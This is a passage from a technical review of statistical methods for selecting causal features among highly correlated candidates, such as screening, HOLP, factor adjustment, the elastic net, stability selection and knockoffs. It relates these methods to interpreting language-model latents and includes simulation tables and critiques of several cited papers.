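2. Fit the outcome equation to the surviving mediators with MCP, and compute a p-value for each $\beta_j$. Compute another for each $\alpha_j$ by ordinary least squares.
3. Report a mediator if the larger of its two p-values is small enough.

The last step, a joint significance test, is conservative. If both coefficients are zero and the two p-values are independent, the chance that both fall below 0.05 is only 0.0025.

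CHIMA keeps this structure but changes each step to handle correlated mediators. It screens mediators by ranking them on the product of the estimated $\alpha_j$ and a $\beta_j$ from a fit that includes all mediators at once. To test $\beta_j$, it then uses a weighted sum of the observations, with weights chosen to keep the noise low and make the sum depend on mediator $j$ but as little as possible on the others. The final test allows for a mediator being inactive because $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ or both are zero, and targets a false discovery rate of 5%.

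Osarfo and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 400 observations and 8,000 candidate mediators, of which four or six were active. The nonzero coefficients were between 0.3 and 1 in size, with random signs. Each dataset also had decoys, some of which only responded to the exposure while others only affected the outcome. The table shows averages over 500 datasets with six active mediators. "Kept" is the share of active mediators that survived the screen, "found" is the share that the whole procedure reported, and "false" is the share of reported mediators that were not active.

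| Correlation between mediators | HIMA kept | HIMA found | HIMA false | CHIMA kept | CHIMA found | CHIMA false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 for every pair | 100% | 73% | 1% | 99% | 76% | 4% |
| 0.85 for neighbours, fading with distance | 100% | 77% | 2% | 100% | 86% | 5% |
| −0.85 for neighbours, alternating and fading | 80% | 42% | 5% | 98% | 78% | 7% |
| Two shared factors | 29% | 27% | 2% | 96% | 91% | 6% |
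| Four shared factors | 14% | 13% | 3% | 95% | 89% | 6% |

With shared factors, the screen caused nearly all of HIMA's misses. It removed most of the active mediators, and HIMA found about 93% of those that reached the regression. With equal correlations, the screen removed no active mediators, and the misses came from the later steps. HIMA's share of false discoveries stayed at or below 5% throughout, so a low error rate among the reported features does not mean that the procedure has found most of the causal ones.

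Osarfo and colleagues write that HIMA's screen ranked mediators by the estimated $\alpha_j$, but their simulation results seem inconsistent with this. In the three settings without shared factors, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.04 and every active mediator has an $\alpha_j$ of at least 0.3 in absolute value, so such a screen should have kept them all. Instead, it lost 20% of them when neighbouring mediators were negatively correlated. A screen that also used each mediator's correlation with the outcome could produce losses like these, so the results are probably better evidence about that kind of screen.

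CHIMA's advantage also depends on the type of correlation. HIMA2, a later version of HIMA that screens on the product of two marginal estimates, found more of the active mediators than CHIMA when all pairs had equal correlations (78%) and when neighbours were positively correlated (97%). With four shared factors, HIMA2 found 75%. CHIMA's tests also help limit false discoveries. When Osarfo and colleagues kept its screen but replaced its tests with the debiased lasso, a standard correction for the lasso's shrinkage, the share of false discoveries rose to between 4% and 13%.

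The methods disagree widely on real data. Osarfo and colleagues looked for genes that mediate the effect of Parkinson's disease on the mix of cell types in the brain, using 57,630 genes from 516 people. Across four cell types, CHIMA reported 97 mediators, and HIMA2 had found only 12 of them. Nobody knows the true mediators, and Osarfo and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses for later validation.

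The causal reading of $\alpha_j\beta_j$ also rests on assumptions that the regression can't test. *Identifying Damage Pathways Linking Sequence Composition to Storage Failure* (Li, Wu and Zhang, 2026) applies a screen, SCAD and a joint test to errors in DNA data storage. It defines the effect through one mediator as the result of changing that mediator to the value it would have under a new exposure, while the other mediators keep their old values. The paper states that the product has this causal meaning only if the identification assumptions hold.

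The standard model also has no term for one mediator affecting another. Simulations often omit these effects too, as in Jérolon, Alarcon and colleagues (2024), *Group lasso based selection for high-dimensional mediation analysis*, where the mediators are causally unrelated. In a language model, however, earlier latents affect later ones. Suppose a latent at layer 5 drives a latent at layer 10, and only the layer 10 latent acts on the output directly. In a regression with both, the layer 5 latent has a coefficient of zero, so a mediation analysis that worked perfectly would leave it out, even though ablating it would change the output.

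## Screening methods that adjust for correlation

Several screening methods adjust for correlations among candidates, which marginal screening does not. Most score each candidate by the part of it that other candidates don't predict, but they differ in which other candidates they use.

### Iterative screening

Fan and Lv proposed a remedy in the paper that introduced the screen:

1. Screen the candidates as usual, keeping about $n/\log n$, and use the lasso or SCAD to select a smaller set from the survivors.
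2. Regress the outcome on the selected set and take the residuals, the part of the outcome that this set doesn't explain.
3. Repeat step 1 on the remaining candidates, with the residuals as the outcome.
4. Stop before the selected sets together contain $n$ candidates, and fit a final penalised regression to all of them.

The residuals are uncorrelated with every feature selected so far, so proxies for those features lose most of their score. A feature whose effect the selected features had masked now gains a score.

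In the earlier three-feature example, the screen kept $x_2$ and the proxy $x_3$ but dropped the causal feature $x_1$. A second round can recover $x_1$ because its covariance with the first-round residuals is still $2 - 2.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$. SCAD on all three features then gives the right coefficients. But the signal is weaker in the second round. With noise of variance 1, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.30 with the residuals, compared with 0.53 with the original outcome.

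Fan and Lv support iterative screening with simulations rather than a theorem. In their example with four causal features, one of them hidden, it kept all four in every one of 200 datasets, even with 1,000 candidates and only 20 observations. The ordinary screen and the lasso never kept all four. But noise made up only about 3% of the outcome's variance, and iterative screening does much worse on noisier data.

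Iterative screening also fails when an early round selects a near-copy of a causal feature. Suppose the causal feature has a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with the copy. Once the copy is in the model, the causal feature's covariance with the residuals is $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$, which is probably too small to detect. Latents that persist across layers could easily produce such near-copies.

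### Conditional screening

Conditional screening starts with a set $C$ of features the researcher already believes matter. Barut and colleagues regress the outcome on $C$ plus each remaining candidate, one at a time, and rank the candidates by the size of their coefficients or by how much they improve the fit.

Their theorem replaces the minimum marginal correlation with a minimum conditional covariance. For some $\kappa < 1/2$, every causal feature outside $C$ must satisfy

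$$|\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y \mid C)| \ge c\,n^{-\kappa},$$

where the left side is the covariance between the parts of $X_j$ and $Y$ that a linear regression on $C$ leaves unexplained. This equals the covariance of $X_j$ with the residuals in iterative screening, so iterative screening is essentially conditional screening with a set $C$ chosen from the data.

If $C$ contains one feature $c$, the conditional covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) - \rho_{jc}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_c, Y)$. In the earlier six-coefficient example, where all correlations are 0.5 and the sixth feature has a marginal covariance of zero, conditioning gives:

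| Remaining candidates | Given feature 1 | Given one irrelevant feature | Given two irrelevant features | Given five irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with coefficient 3 | 2.625 | 3.375 | 2.75 | 2.125 |
| Sixth feature, coefficient −7.5 | −2.625 | −1.875 | −2.5 | −3.125 |
| Irrelevant features | 1.125 | 1.875 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Conditioning on the first feature recovers the sixth. The starting set matters, because conditioning on a single irrelevant feature leaves the sixth tied in size with all the remaining irrelevant ones. Conditioning on two irrelevant features breaks the tie, and conditioning on five ranks the sixth feature first. Barut and colleagues found the same in simulations with 100 observations and five randomly chosen irrelevant features.

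Conditioning on irrelevant features helps here because every candidate contains the same shared signal, and a handful of them together measure it well. This wouldn't work if the six causal features were correlated only with each other, because conditioning on candidates outside that group would leave the sixth feature's covariance at zero.

Conditioning on one true causal feature can even hide another. If feature 6 has a coefficient of −4 instead of −7.5, its marginal covariance is 3.5. Given feature 1, its covariance is zero, while every irrelevant feature has a covariance of 2. Adding feature 2 to $C$ makes feature 6 detectable again, with a covariance of −1.17 compared with 0.83 for the irrelevant features. The condition on the conditional covariance is therefore no easier to verify than the condition it replaces.

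Conditioning does reliably reduce the number of proxies when all pairs of candidates are equally correlated. The bound on the kept set now depends on the largest eigenvalue of the conditional covariance matrix. With $q$ features in $C$ and $d$ candidates outside it, this eigenvalue is

$$(1-r) + rd\,\frac{1-r}{1-r+rq}.$$

For 16,384 latents with pairwise correlations of 0.3, conditioning on ten features reduces the largest eigenvalue from 4,916 to about 930, and conditioning on a hundred reduces it to about 112.

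The choice of score matters for near-copies of features in $C$. If a candidate's correlation with a conditioning feature is 0.99, only 14% of its standard deviation is left after adjusting for that feature, so its coefficient has a standard error about seven times as large as usual. Noise alone could put it near the top of a ranking by coefficient size. Ranking by improvement in fit avoids this.

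To choose a cut-off, Barut and colleagues shuffle the candidates' values across prompts while leaving the outcome and $C$ in place. Any coefficient in the shuffled data is noise, so they keep only candidates whose real coefficients exceed the 99th percentile of the shuffled ones. About 4,260 of 425,984 irrelevant latents would still pass, so a long list probably needs the stricter version, which uses the largest shuffled coefficient as the cut-off.

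### Forward regression

Forward regression starts with an empty conditioning set and, at each step, adds the candidate feature that most reduces the squared error given those already chosen.

This solves the six-coefficient example. The first step selects one of the features with a coefficient of 3, and the sixth feature then outranks every irrelevant one. With enough data, six steps select exactly the six causal features.

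The three-feature example is harder because the proxy $x_3$ has the largest marginal correlation, so forward regression selects it first. The second step adds $x_2$ and the third adds $x_1$. Stopping after two steps therefore misses $x_1$, which is causal. After three steps, the set contains both causal features and the proxy, and a SCAD fit can then remove the proxy.

Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Greedy Forward Regression for Variable Screening*, speed up forward regression by adding several candidates per step. With a single step, their method is the same as the marginal screen. They also show that forward regression can find all the causal features in as many steps as there are causal features. The conditions for this result must exclude proxies like $x_3$, since in this example two steps never find both $x_1$ and $x_2$, however many prompts there are.

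*Sharp Convergence Rates for Forward Regression in High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Models* (Kozbur, 2017) bounds the prediction error and the number of selected features without assuming a minimum coefficient size or an irrepresentable condition. These bounds don't guarantee that the selected features are the right ones, because a set containing $x_2$ and $x_3$ also predicts well.

### High-dimensional least-squares projection

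Wang and Leng (2015), in *High-dimensional Ordinary Least-squares Projection for Screening Variables*, score all the candidates jointly in one step. Their method, HOLP, computes

$$\hat\beta = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} Y$$

and keeps the candidates with the largest absolute entries. When $p$ exceeds $n$, many coefficient vectors fit the outcome exactly, and this formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. It is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, the opposite extreme from the marginal screen.

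Let $X = VDU^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the data matrix. Without noise, the marginal screen's scores are $UD^2U^\top\beta$. The entries of $D^2$ are largest for directions in which many candidates vary together, so a shared factor dominates these scores. HOLP adjusts for this correlation by removing the $D^2$ weights, which gives scores of $UU^\top\beta$.

In the six-coefficient example, when $p$ is much larger than $n$, the HOLP scores are roughly proportional to 1.5 for the first five features, −3.75 for the sixth and nearly 0 for the irrelevant ones. This ranking is correct, and HOLP needs no starting set to produce it.

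HOLP takes about $n^2p$ multiplications. For 425,984 candidates and 200 prompts, that is 17 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. If the data are centred, $XX^\top$ has no inverse, so Wang and Leng add a small ridge penalty. In their simulations, a penalty of 10 gave results similar to those of the basic formula.

They compared the methods on 10,000 candidates with 200 observations, keeping 200 candidates each time. The table shows how often all the causal features survived when the causal features explained 90% of the outcome's variance:

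| Dependence between candidates | Marginal screen | Iterative screening | Forward regression | HOLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every pair | 55% | 42% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.9 for every pair | 3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Two shared factors | 1% | 35% | 99% | 99% |
| Ten shared factors | 0% | 6% | 70% | 85% |
| Twenty shared factors | 0% | 1% | 23% | 54% |
| Three groups of five near-copies, all causal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
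| Proxies with stronger marginal correlations than the causal features | 0% | 0% | 21% | 100% |

The methods differ most in how they handle near-copies. Once iterative screening or forward regression has selected one feature from each group, the other twelve barely improve the fit, so neither method can distinguish them from noise. Methods that score every feature in one step keep all fifteen.

Even HOLP usually fails at a correlation of 0.9. After the shared factor is removed, each causal feature has a correlation of only about 0.18 with the rest of the outcome, close to the cut-off of about 0.16 that noise sets for the top 200. Which causal features are kept therefore depends largely on sampling error. Keeping 1,000 candidates instead of 200 raised the success rate to around 50%. HOLP also did worse with noisier outcomes. When the causal features explained half of the variance, its success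 rate fell from 99% to 45% with two shared factors and from 85% to 5% with ten.

HOLP's theorem has no condition on marginal correlations, but it requires causal coefficients that aren't too small and limits the condition number of $\Sigma$ (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest). If the condition number grows like $n^\tau$, the smallest causal coefficient shrinks like $n^{-\kappa}$, and the number of causal features grows like $n^\nu$, then the guarantee requires $2\kappa + 5\tau + \nu < 1$.

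*On the consistency theory of high dimensional variable screening* (Wang, Leng and Dunson, 2015) gives a version for a fixed sample size. The number of observations sufficient for HOLP grows with the fourth power of the condition number. The corresponding result for the marginal screen with five equal effects requires every correlation to be below 0.1. The HOLP result has no such limit, but for 16,384 candidates with pairwise correlations of 0.3, the condition number is about 7,000. Its fourth power is about 2 × 10^15, which makes the sufficient sample size impractically large. If some candidates are exact sums of others, the condition number is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

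*Conditional variable screening via ordinary least squares projection* (2019) combines HOLP with conditioning on features already known to matter.

### Removing shared factors first

HOLP reduces the influence of shared factors implicitly. Factor-adjusted selection, a method of Fan, Ke and Wang, removes them explicitly before the penalised regression. It starts from the model

$$X_j = b_j^\top F + u_j,$$

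where $F$ contains a few factors common to many candidates and $u_j$ is the part specific to candidate $j$. Substituting this into the linear model gives

$$Y = \Big(\sum_j \beta_j b_j\Big)^{\!\top} F + \sum_j \beta_j u_j + \varepsilon .$$

The specific parts have the same coefficients as the original candidates. A researcher can therefore estimate $F$ by principal components, subtract its contribution from each candidate, and fit a penalised regression on what is left, with the factors as unpenalised variables.

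The method requires the specific parts of the candidates, rather than the candidates themselves, to satisfy the irrepresentable condition. In the six-coefficient example, one common factor produces all the correlation, so removing it lowers the irrepresentable sum from 0.57 to zero. Removing it also makes a marginal screen rank the features correctly.

Factor adjustment suits correlation that comes from a few common causes, such as the topic or format of a prompt. It doesn't separate a latent from its near-copy at the next layer, because the two remain nearly the same after the common factors are removed. It can also discard a causal feature that closely tracks a factor. For example, a model might use a general HTML latent that has a correlation of 0.95 with the factor behind hundreds of other HTML latents. Removing the factor leaves about 10% of that latent's variance, and the regression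 will attribute most of the latent's effect to the factor.

### Penalising redundancy

Minimum-redundancy selection looks for candidates that are related to the outcome but not to each other. Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, give each candidate a weight $\theta_k \ge 0$ and minimise

$$-\sum_k \theta_k D(X_k, Y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l}\theta_k\theta_l D(X_k, X_l) + \sum_k \text{penalty}(\theta_k).$$

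$D$ measures dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero only when two variables are independent. The penalty can be the lasso, SCAD or MCP. A second stage uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the candidates, to control the share of false discoveries.

The criterion accounts for correlation between candidates, but it can't recover a hidden feature. With the lasso penalty, a candidate gets a positive weight only if $D(X_k, Y)$ is at least $\lambda$, so it must pass a marginal screen. With any of the three penalties, a candidate that is marginally independent of the outcome gets a weight of zero. If the variables are jointly normal, this excludes the sixth feature in the six-coefficient example.

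The criterion can also give a proxy more weight than a causal feature. In the three-feature example, with noise of variance 1 and the squared correlation as $D$, the weights without a penalty are 0.006 for $x_1$, 0.36 for $x_2$ and 0.63 for the proxy $x_3$. A lasso penalty of just 0.01 removes $x_1$ and keeps the proxy.

Naylor and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies which weights are zero in the population version of the criterion. As this example shows, the latents with zero weights can differ from those with zero regression coefficients. The method is therefore better suited to producing a short, varied list of predictive latents than to finding the set $S$.

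### A separate conditioning set for each candidate

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity*, choose a different conditioning set for each candidate, using only the relationships between candidates:

1. Fit a lasso that predicts $X_j$ from all the other candidates. The candidates with nonzero coefficients form its neighbourhood.
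2. Regress the outcome on $X_j$ and its neighbourhood by least squares, and record the coefficient of $X_j$.
3. Keep the candidates whose coefficients are large enough.

If the neighbourhood is correct, the part of $X_j$ that it doesn't predict is uncorrelated with every other candidate. The coefficient in step 2 then estimates $\beta_j$, even though the regression leaves out most of the features that affect the outcome. The method can therefore detect hidden features, and it allows for a very large number of causal features, which would suit a behaviour that depends on thousands of latents with small effects.

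In exchange, the method requires neighbourhoods much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 14 for 200 prompts. Candidates outside a neighbourhood must satisfy a version of the irrepresentable condition with respect to those inside it, and the nonzero coefficients in step 1 can't be too small. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix must also be bounded away from zero.

The six-coefficient example violates these conditions. With 2,000 equally correlated candidates, each candidate's neighbourhood contains all 1,999 others, each with a coefficient of 0.0005. Factor adjustment handles this case easily, while neighbourhood regression is better suited to cases where a latent is correlated with a few specific others.

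The first step doesn't use the outcome, so Xiong and colleagues can also estimate neighbourhoods from observations that have no recorded outcome. For a language model, these observations can come from ordinary text, but latents may be correlated differently there than on the prompts for a particular task. The step also takes a lot of computation because it fits a separate lasso for every candidate.

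### Which assumptions suit latents

Latents plausibly share a few common factors, because the language, topic and format of a text each affect many latents at once. The statistical papers don't test on language models whether those factors explain most of the correlation, or how large latents' neighbourhoods are. Researchers could estimate both from activations alone, using much more text than the prompts in a typical selection study. The minimum conditional covariance is harder to check because it depends on which latents are causal.

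Other assumptions look doubtful. HOLP's theorem requires a symmetric distribution, which sparse latents don't have. The assumptions about HOLP's condition number and the smallest eigenvalue in neighbourhood regression are also doubtful when the list covers several layers, because some candidates are near-copies or sums of others and can be predicted almost exactly from them. Rare latents make the limits on extreme values in conditional screening and neighbourhood regression hard to satisfy, since an on-off latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens is about 32 standard deviations above its mean when it fires.

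All of these methods except minimum-redundancy selection also rely on a linear or generalised linear model. Guo and colleagues measured large curvature terms, which suggest that such models are often poor approximations, and adjusting for correlation doesn't fix that.

| Method | Dependence it tolerates | Prior knowledge needed | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative screening | Proxies and hidden features, when the signal is strong | None | An early near-copy keeps out the causal feature |
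| Conditional screening | Correlation that the conditioning set captures | A useful conditioning set | The set can leave a feature hidden or hide a new one |
| Forward regression | A few shared factors | When to stop | Takes strong proxies first and misses causal near-copies |
| HOLP | Shared factors and groups of near-copies | How many candidates to keep | Weak signals after removing the shared part; no guarantee under exact dependence |
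| Factor adjustment | A few common causes | The number of factors | Near-copies, and causal features that track a factor |
| Sparse minimum redundancy | Redundant candidates and nonlinear relationships | A dependence measure and a false discovery rate | Hidden features, and proxies of several causal features |
| Neighbourhood regression | Links to a few other candidates, even with many small effects | None | Factors that link all candidates, and exact dependence |

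## When correlated features cannot be told apart

Most methods that adjust for correlation struggle with near-copies, either because the data include too few prompts on which the two features differ or because the features agree on every prompt. More observational data will eventually show which feature has the nonzero coefficient in the first case, but not in the second.

Two features illustrate both cases. Feature 1 is causal in the regression sense, with a coefficient of 1, and feature 2 is a proxy with a coefficient of 0. Their correlation is $r$, and the noise in the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$.

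### Variance inflation

With $n$ prompts and standardised features, the least-squares coefficients have the covariance matrix

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r \\ -r & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coefficient therefore has variance $\sigma^2/(n(1-r^2))$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for uncorrelated features. The ratio $1/(1-r^2)$ is the variance inflation factor. It is also the factor by which a researcher must multiply the number of prompts to get the same precision:

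| Correlation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample multiplier | 1.3 | 5.3 | 50 | 500 |

For a longer list of candidates, $r^2$ becomes the share of a feature's variance that all the others together explain. Guo and colleagues found median lower bounds of 78 to 142 for latents, which means an experiment would need roughly a hundred times as many prompts.

The off-diagonal entries are negative, so when one coefficient comes out too large, the other usually comes out too small. The sum of the two coefficients has variance $2\sigma^2/(n(1+r))$ and their difference has variance $2\sigma^2/(n(1-r))$. At $r = 0.99$, the variance of the difference is 199 times that of the sum. The data determine the pair's total effect well, but how that effect is split between the two features remains very uncertain.

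With 200 prompts, $r = 0.99$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.5, and the proxy gets the larger coefficient in about 16% of samples. With 2,000 prompts, this happens in fewer than 0.1%.

In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the same instability to the small eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For two features, the small eigenvalue is $1-r$ and its eigenvector is proportional to $(1, -1)$, so the error pushes the two weights in opposite directions. With more features, similar ones can get large weights of alternating sign, even when the regression predicts well on new data. Ridge regression reduces this effect, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can still change a lot with the penalty strength while prediction quality hardly changes.

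Separating the effects of two on-off latents requires prompts where they disagree, and these are rare when the latents are highly correlated. If each latent fires on half of all prompts and their correlation is 0.99, they disagree on 0.5% of prompts. A sample of 200 prompts contains one disagreement on average, and about 37% of samples that size contain none. Searching a large corpus for disagreements can yield a more useful sample. If the latents disagree on half of the chosen prompts, with each firing alone equally often, their correlation in the sample is zero. Choosing prompts by the latents' values doesn't bias the coefficients if the linear model is right, though the language model may behave differently on such unusual prompts.

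### Exact duplicates

If $r = 1$, the correlation matrix has no inverse, and the coefficient pairs $(1-t, t)$ make identical predictions for every $t$. These include $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2)$. This is the case for the two coordinates that always agree, so the true effect of editing one of them could be anything.

Adding a penalty can still single out one of these solutions, but the choice reflects only the penalty. Ridge regression gives $t = 0.5$ because an even split has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The lasso penalty is the same for every $t$ between 0 and 1, so the solution depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

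### The attribution impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They consider a predictive model that someone trains repeatedly with different random seeds. Each trained model $f$ gives feature $j$ an importance $\varphi_j(f)$, such as its average SHAP value (a share of each prediction) in absolute terms. They define the properties as follows:

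- **Faithful:** a ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every trained model.
- **Complete:** for every pair, the ranking places one feature above the other, with no ties.

The argument also depends on the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one trained model gives $j$ more importance and another gives $k$ more. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Stability requires that order for every model, but faithfulness requires the reverse order for the model that gives $k$ more importance, which is a contradiction.

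The proof is valid, so the theorem's importance depends on its premises. Stability is a very strict requirement, since a single exception among a million models violates it. It also may not be what interpretability researchers need. If they are studying one fixed language model, they need facts about that network, which can be true even if a retrained network would differ. The theorem is more relevant to regressions fitted to the network's latents, because the coefficients change with the set of prompts.

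Faithfulness here means agreement with a fitted model, which can be wrong. In the running example with 200 prompts, 16% of fitted regressions wrongly favour the proxy, and a ranking faithful to one of them would too.

Completeness is the easiest property to give up. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importances over about 25 trained models and treating features as tied if their difference isn't statistically clear. Averaging removes the randomness of training, but retraining on the same data adds no new evidence about which feature is causal.

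The Rashomon property is the least supported premise when the two features are a causal feature and its proxy. Caraker and colleagues claim that it holds at any correlation above zero, for any training method that treats the features symmetrically. But their proof of this also requires that swapping the two features leave the data unchanged, which isn't true of a causal feature and its proxy. They checked their core proof by computer, but that proof assumes the Rashomon property, so the check doesn't support the premise.

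In their own simulations, retrained models disagreed about the order of two features with equal coefficients roughly half the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.95, but never disagreed when the coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5. In another set of runs in the same paper, models disagreed 27% of the time at a correlation of 0.95 with the same difference in coefficients, so it is unclear how large the difference must be for retrained models to agree reliably.

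In real data, too, how often two features swap places depends on more than their correlation. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

The paper also claims that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any correlation above zero. This is false in general. If two causal features have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a large-sample lasso gives each a coefficient of $1 - \lambda/1.5$, so both stay in the model for any $\lambda$ below 1.5.

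### Interventions that leave the correlation in place

Caraker and colleagues also argue that intervening may not help much. They consider a soft intervention, which sets one feature but lets the other change with it, as it does in natural data. Rewriting a prompt to add a concept is roughly a soft intervention, because it changes every latent that responds to the concept.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the two features has the coefficient of 1. Under a soft intervention on feature 1, the outcome responds with slope $\beta_1 + r\beta_2$. The slope is 1 if feature 1 is the causal one and $r$ if feature 2 is. To detect a difference of $1-r$, the researcher needs about

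$$n \approx \frac{K\sigma^2}{(1-r)^2}$$

samples, where $K$ is about 10.8 if the chance of each kind of error is 5%.

The $1/(1-r)^2$ rate is correct for someone who looks only at how the outcome varies with feature 1. But feature 2 doesn't follow feature 1 exactly, and a researcher who records both can use the differences between them. Comparing the two hypotheses directly then takes only about $K\sigma^2/(2(1-r))$ samples. The $1/(1-r)^2$ rate therefore results from ignoring feature 2 and is not a general limit on soft interventions. The paper's own bound for a regression on both features also grows only as $1/(1-r)$.

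An intervention that breaks the correlation completely removes the dependence on $r$. The slope is then 1 or 0, and $K\sigma^2$ samples are enough. For $\sigma^2 = 1$, the approximate numbers are:

| Design | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.99$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft intervention, feature 2 ignored | 1,080 | 108,000 | impossible |
| Soft intervention, both features recorded | 54 | 540 | impossible |
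| Correlation broken | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A researcher can edit one latent in a language model without changing the others at that layer. Comparing runs of the same prompt with and without the edit also removes most of the noise, because the network's computation is deterministic.

### Selecting groups

When only observational data are available, one option is to select clusters of correlated features rather than individual features. Ganguli, Todem and Maiti (2022), in *Error Controlled Feature Selection for Ultrahigh Dimensional and Highly Correlated Feature Space*, consider data in which pairwise correlations often exceed 0.99. They argue that it is unrealistic to claim that only one feature in a cluster is associated with the outcome, and more sensible to claim that at least one is. They count a selected cluster as a true discovery if it is a good proxy for at least one truly relevant feature.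 The cluster false discovery rate is the expected share of selected clusters that are not good proxies for any truly relevant feature.

Their procedure screens the features, groups the ones that remain, and fits a neural network to one representative per group. The representative is the member with the strongest marginal association with the outcome, so it can be a proxy rather than the causal feature. They test the procedure's error control in simulations but don't prove that it holds.

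Ganguli and colleagues typically merge two clusters of features if any member of one has a correlation above 0.9 with any member of the other. This can discard a distinction that the data could support, because separating features with a correlation of 0.9 takes only about five times as many prompts as separating uncorrelated ones. Merging can also form chains. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. Latents that change gradually from layer to layer could therefore end up in one group even though the first and last have little in common.

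### The elastic net

The elastic net keeps correlated features together without requiring groups in advance. It adds a ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$, to the lasso's objective, whose own penalty has weight $\lambda_1$ here. The ridge penalty makes it cheaper to spread a given total over several features. If both features in a pair have positive coefficients, the coefficients differ by

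$$\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1 - r + \lambda_2},$$

where $c_j$ is feature $j$'s sample covariance with the outcome. Near-duplicates have nearly equal covariances, so they get nearly equal coefficients.

More data doesn't change this if the penalties stay fixed. With unlimited prompts, $r = 0.99$ and both penalties at 0.1, the elastic net gives the causal feature a coefficient of 0.47 and the proxy 0.38. The lasso with the same $\lambda_1$ gives them 0.9 and 0. The elastic net is more stable in small samples, but in large ones it keeps a proxy that the lasso would remove.

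### Stability selection

Stability selection runs a method such as the lasso on many random subsamples, usually half the data each, and records how often the method selects each feature. It keeps the features selected in more than a set share of the subsamples, such as 80%.

Near-duplicate features can cause vote splitting. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that the lasso tends to choose only one feature from a highly correlated group, so each member is selected in only some of the subsamples. Stability selection can then rank the whole group below a separate feature with a weaker signal. In the running example with $r = 0.99$, the causal feature ranks first in about 76% of 100-prompt subsamples on average, and the proxy ranks first in 24%. If the lasso stops after the first feature, neither reaches an 80% threshold, although the lasso selects one of them in nearly every subsample.

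Counting votes for the group solves this, but *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that the result then depends on a clustering fixed in advance. The paper instead looks for several stable models and describes how they relate using a continuous measure of similarity, so two models that each contain a different member of a correlated pair count as similar.

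### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs give each feature a synthetic copy that acts as a control. The copies have the same correlations with one another, and with the other original features, as the originals do. The researcher generates them without using the outcome, fits the originals and copies together, and gives each feature a score $W_j$ that is positive if the original looks more important than its copy. For an irrelevant feature, the sign of $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so large negative scores indicate how many large positive ones are false. The procedure keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$, for the smallest threshold $t$ at which

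$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

Here $q$ is the target false discovery rate. With $q = 0.1$, the procedure returns at least ten features or none, so it suits long lists, such as the autoencoder latents researchers have applied it to.

Strong correlation between features makes the copies too similar to the originals. The copy of feature 1 must have the same correlation with feature 2 as feature 1 does, so it has to resemble feature 1. If the two features have correlation $r$ and both copies are equally correlated with their originals, the correlation between an original and its copy is at least $2r - 1$, or 0.98 when $r = 0.99$.

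The running example shows the loss of power. With 200 prompts and $r = 0.99$, a normal approximation suggests that the causal feature has the strongest association with the outcome in 71% of samples, the proxy in 13%, and one of the two copies in 16%. Across many such pairs, keeping every original feature that ranked first would give an estimated false discovery rate of about 19%. Reaching a 10% target would require a higher threshold, which would exclude some causal features. At $r = 0.999$, the causal feature ranks first in only 39% of samples, and a copy does in 38%.

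Knockoffs also require knowing the joint distribution of the features. If a researcher estimates it badly, a proxy can be more correlated with the causal feature than the proxy's knockoff copy is, and can score higher than the copy because of that correlation, even if the proxy has no effect of its own. Ganguli and colleagues report that model-X knockoffs typically failed to control the false discovery rate in a simple simulation with high multicollinearity.

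The table compares the methods on one causal feature and one proxy:

| Method | $r = 0.99$, 200 prompts | $r = 0.99$, unlimited prompts | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | One or both; the proxy enters first in 16% of samples | The causal feature | An arbitrary choice |
| Group selection | The pair | The pair | The pair |
| Elastic net | Usually both, with similar weights | Both, at fixed penalties | Both, with equal weights |
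| Stability selection with the lasso | Split votes, possibly neither | The causal feature | Depends on how the lasso breaks ties |
| Knockoffs | The causal feature, the proxy or neither | The causal feature, if the list has enough other discoveries | Neither |

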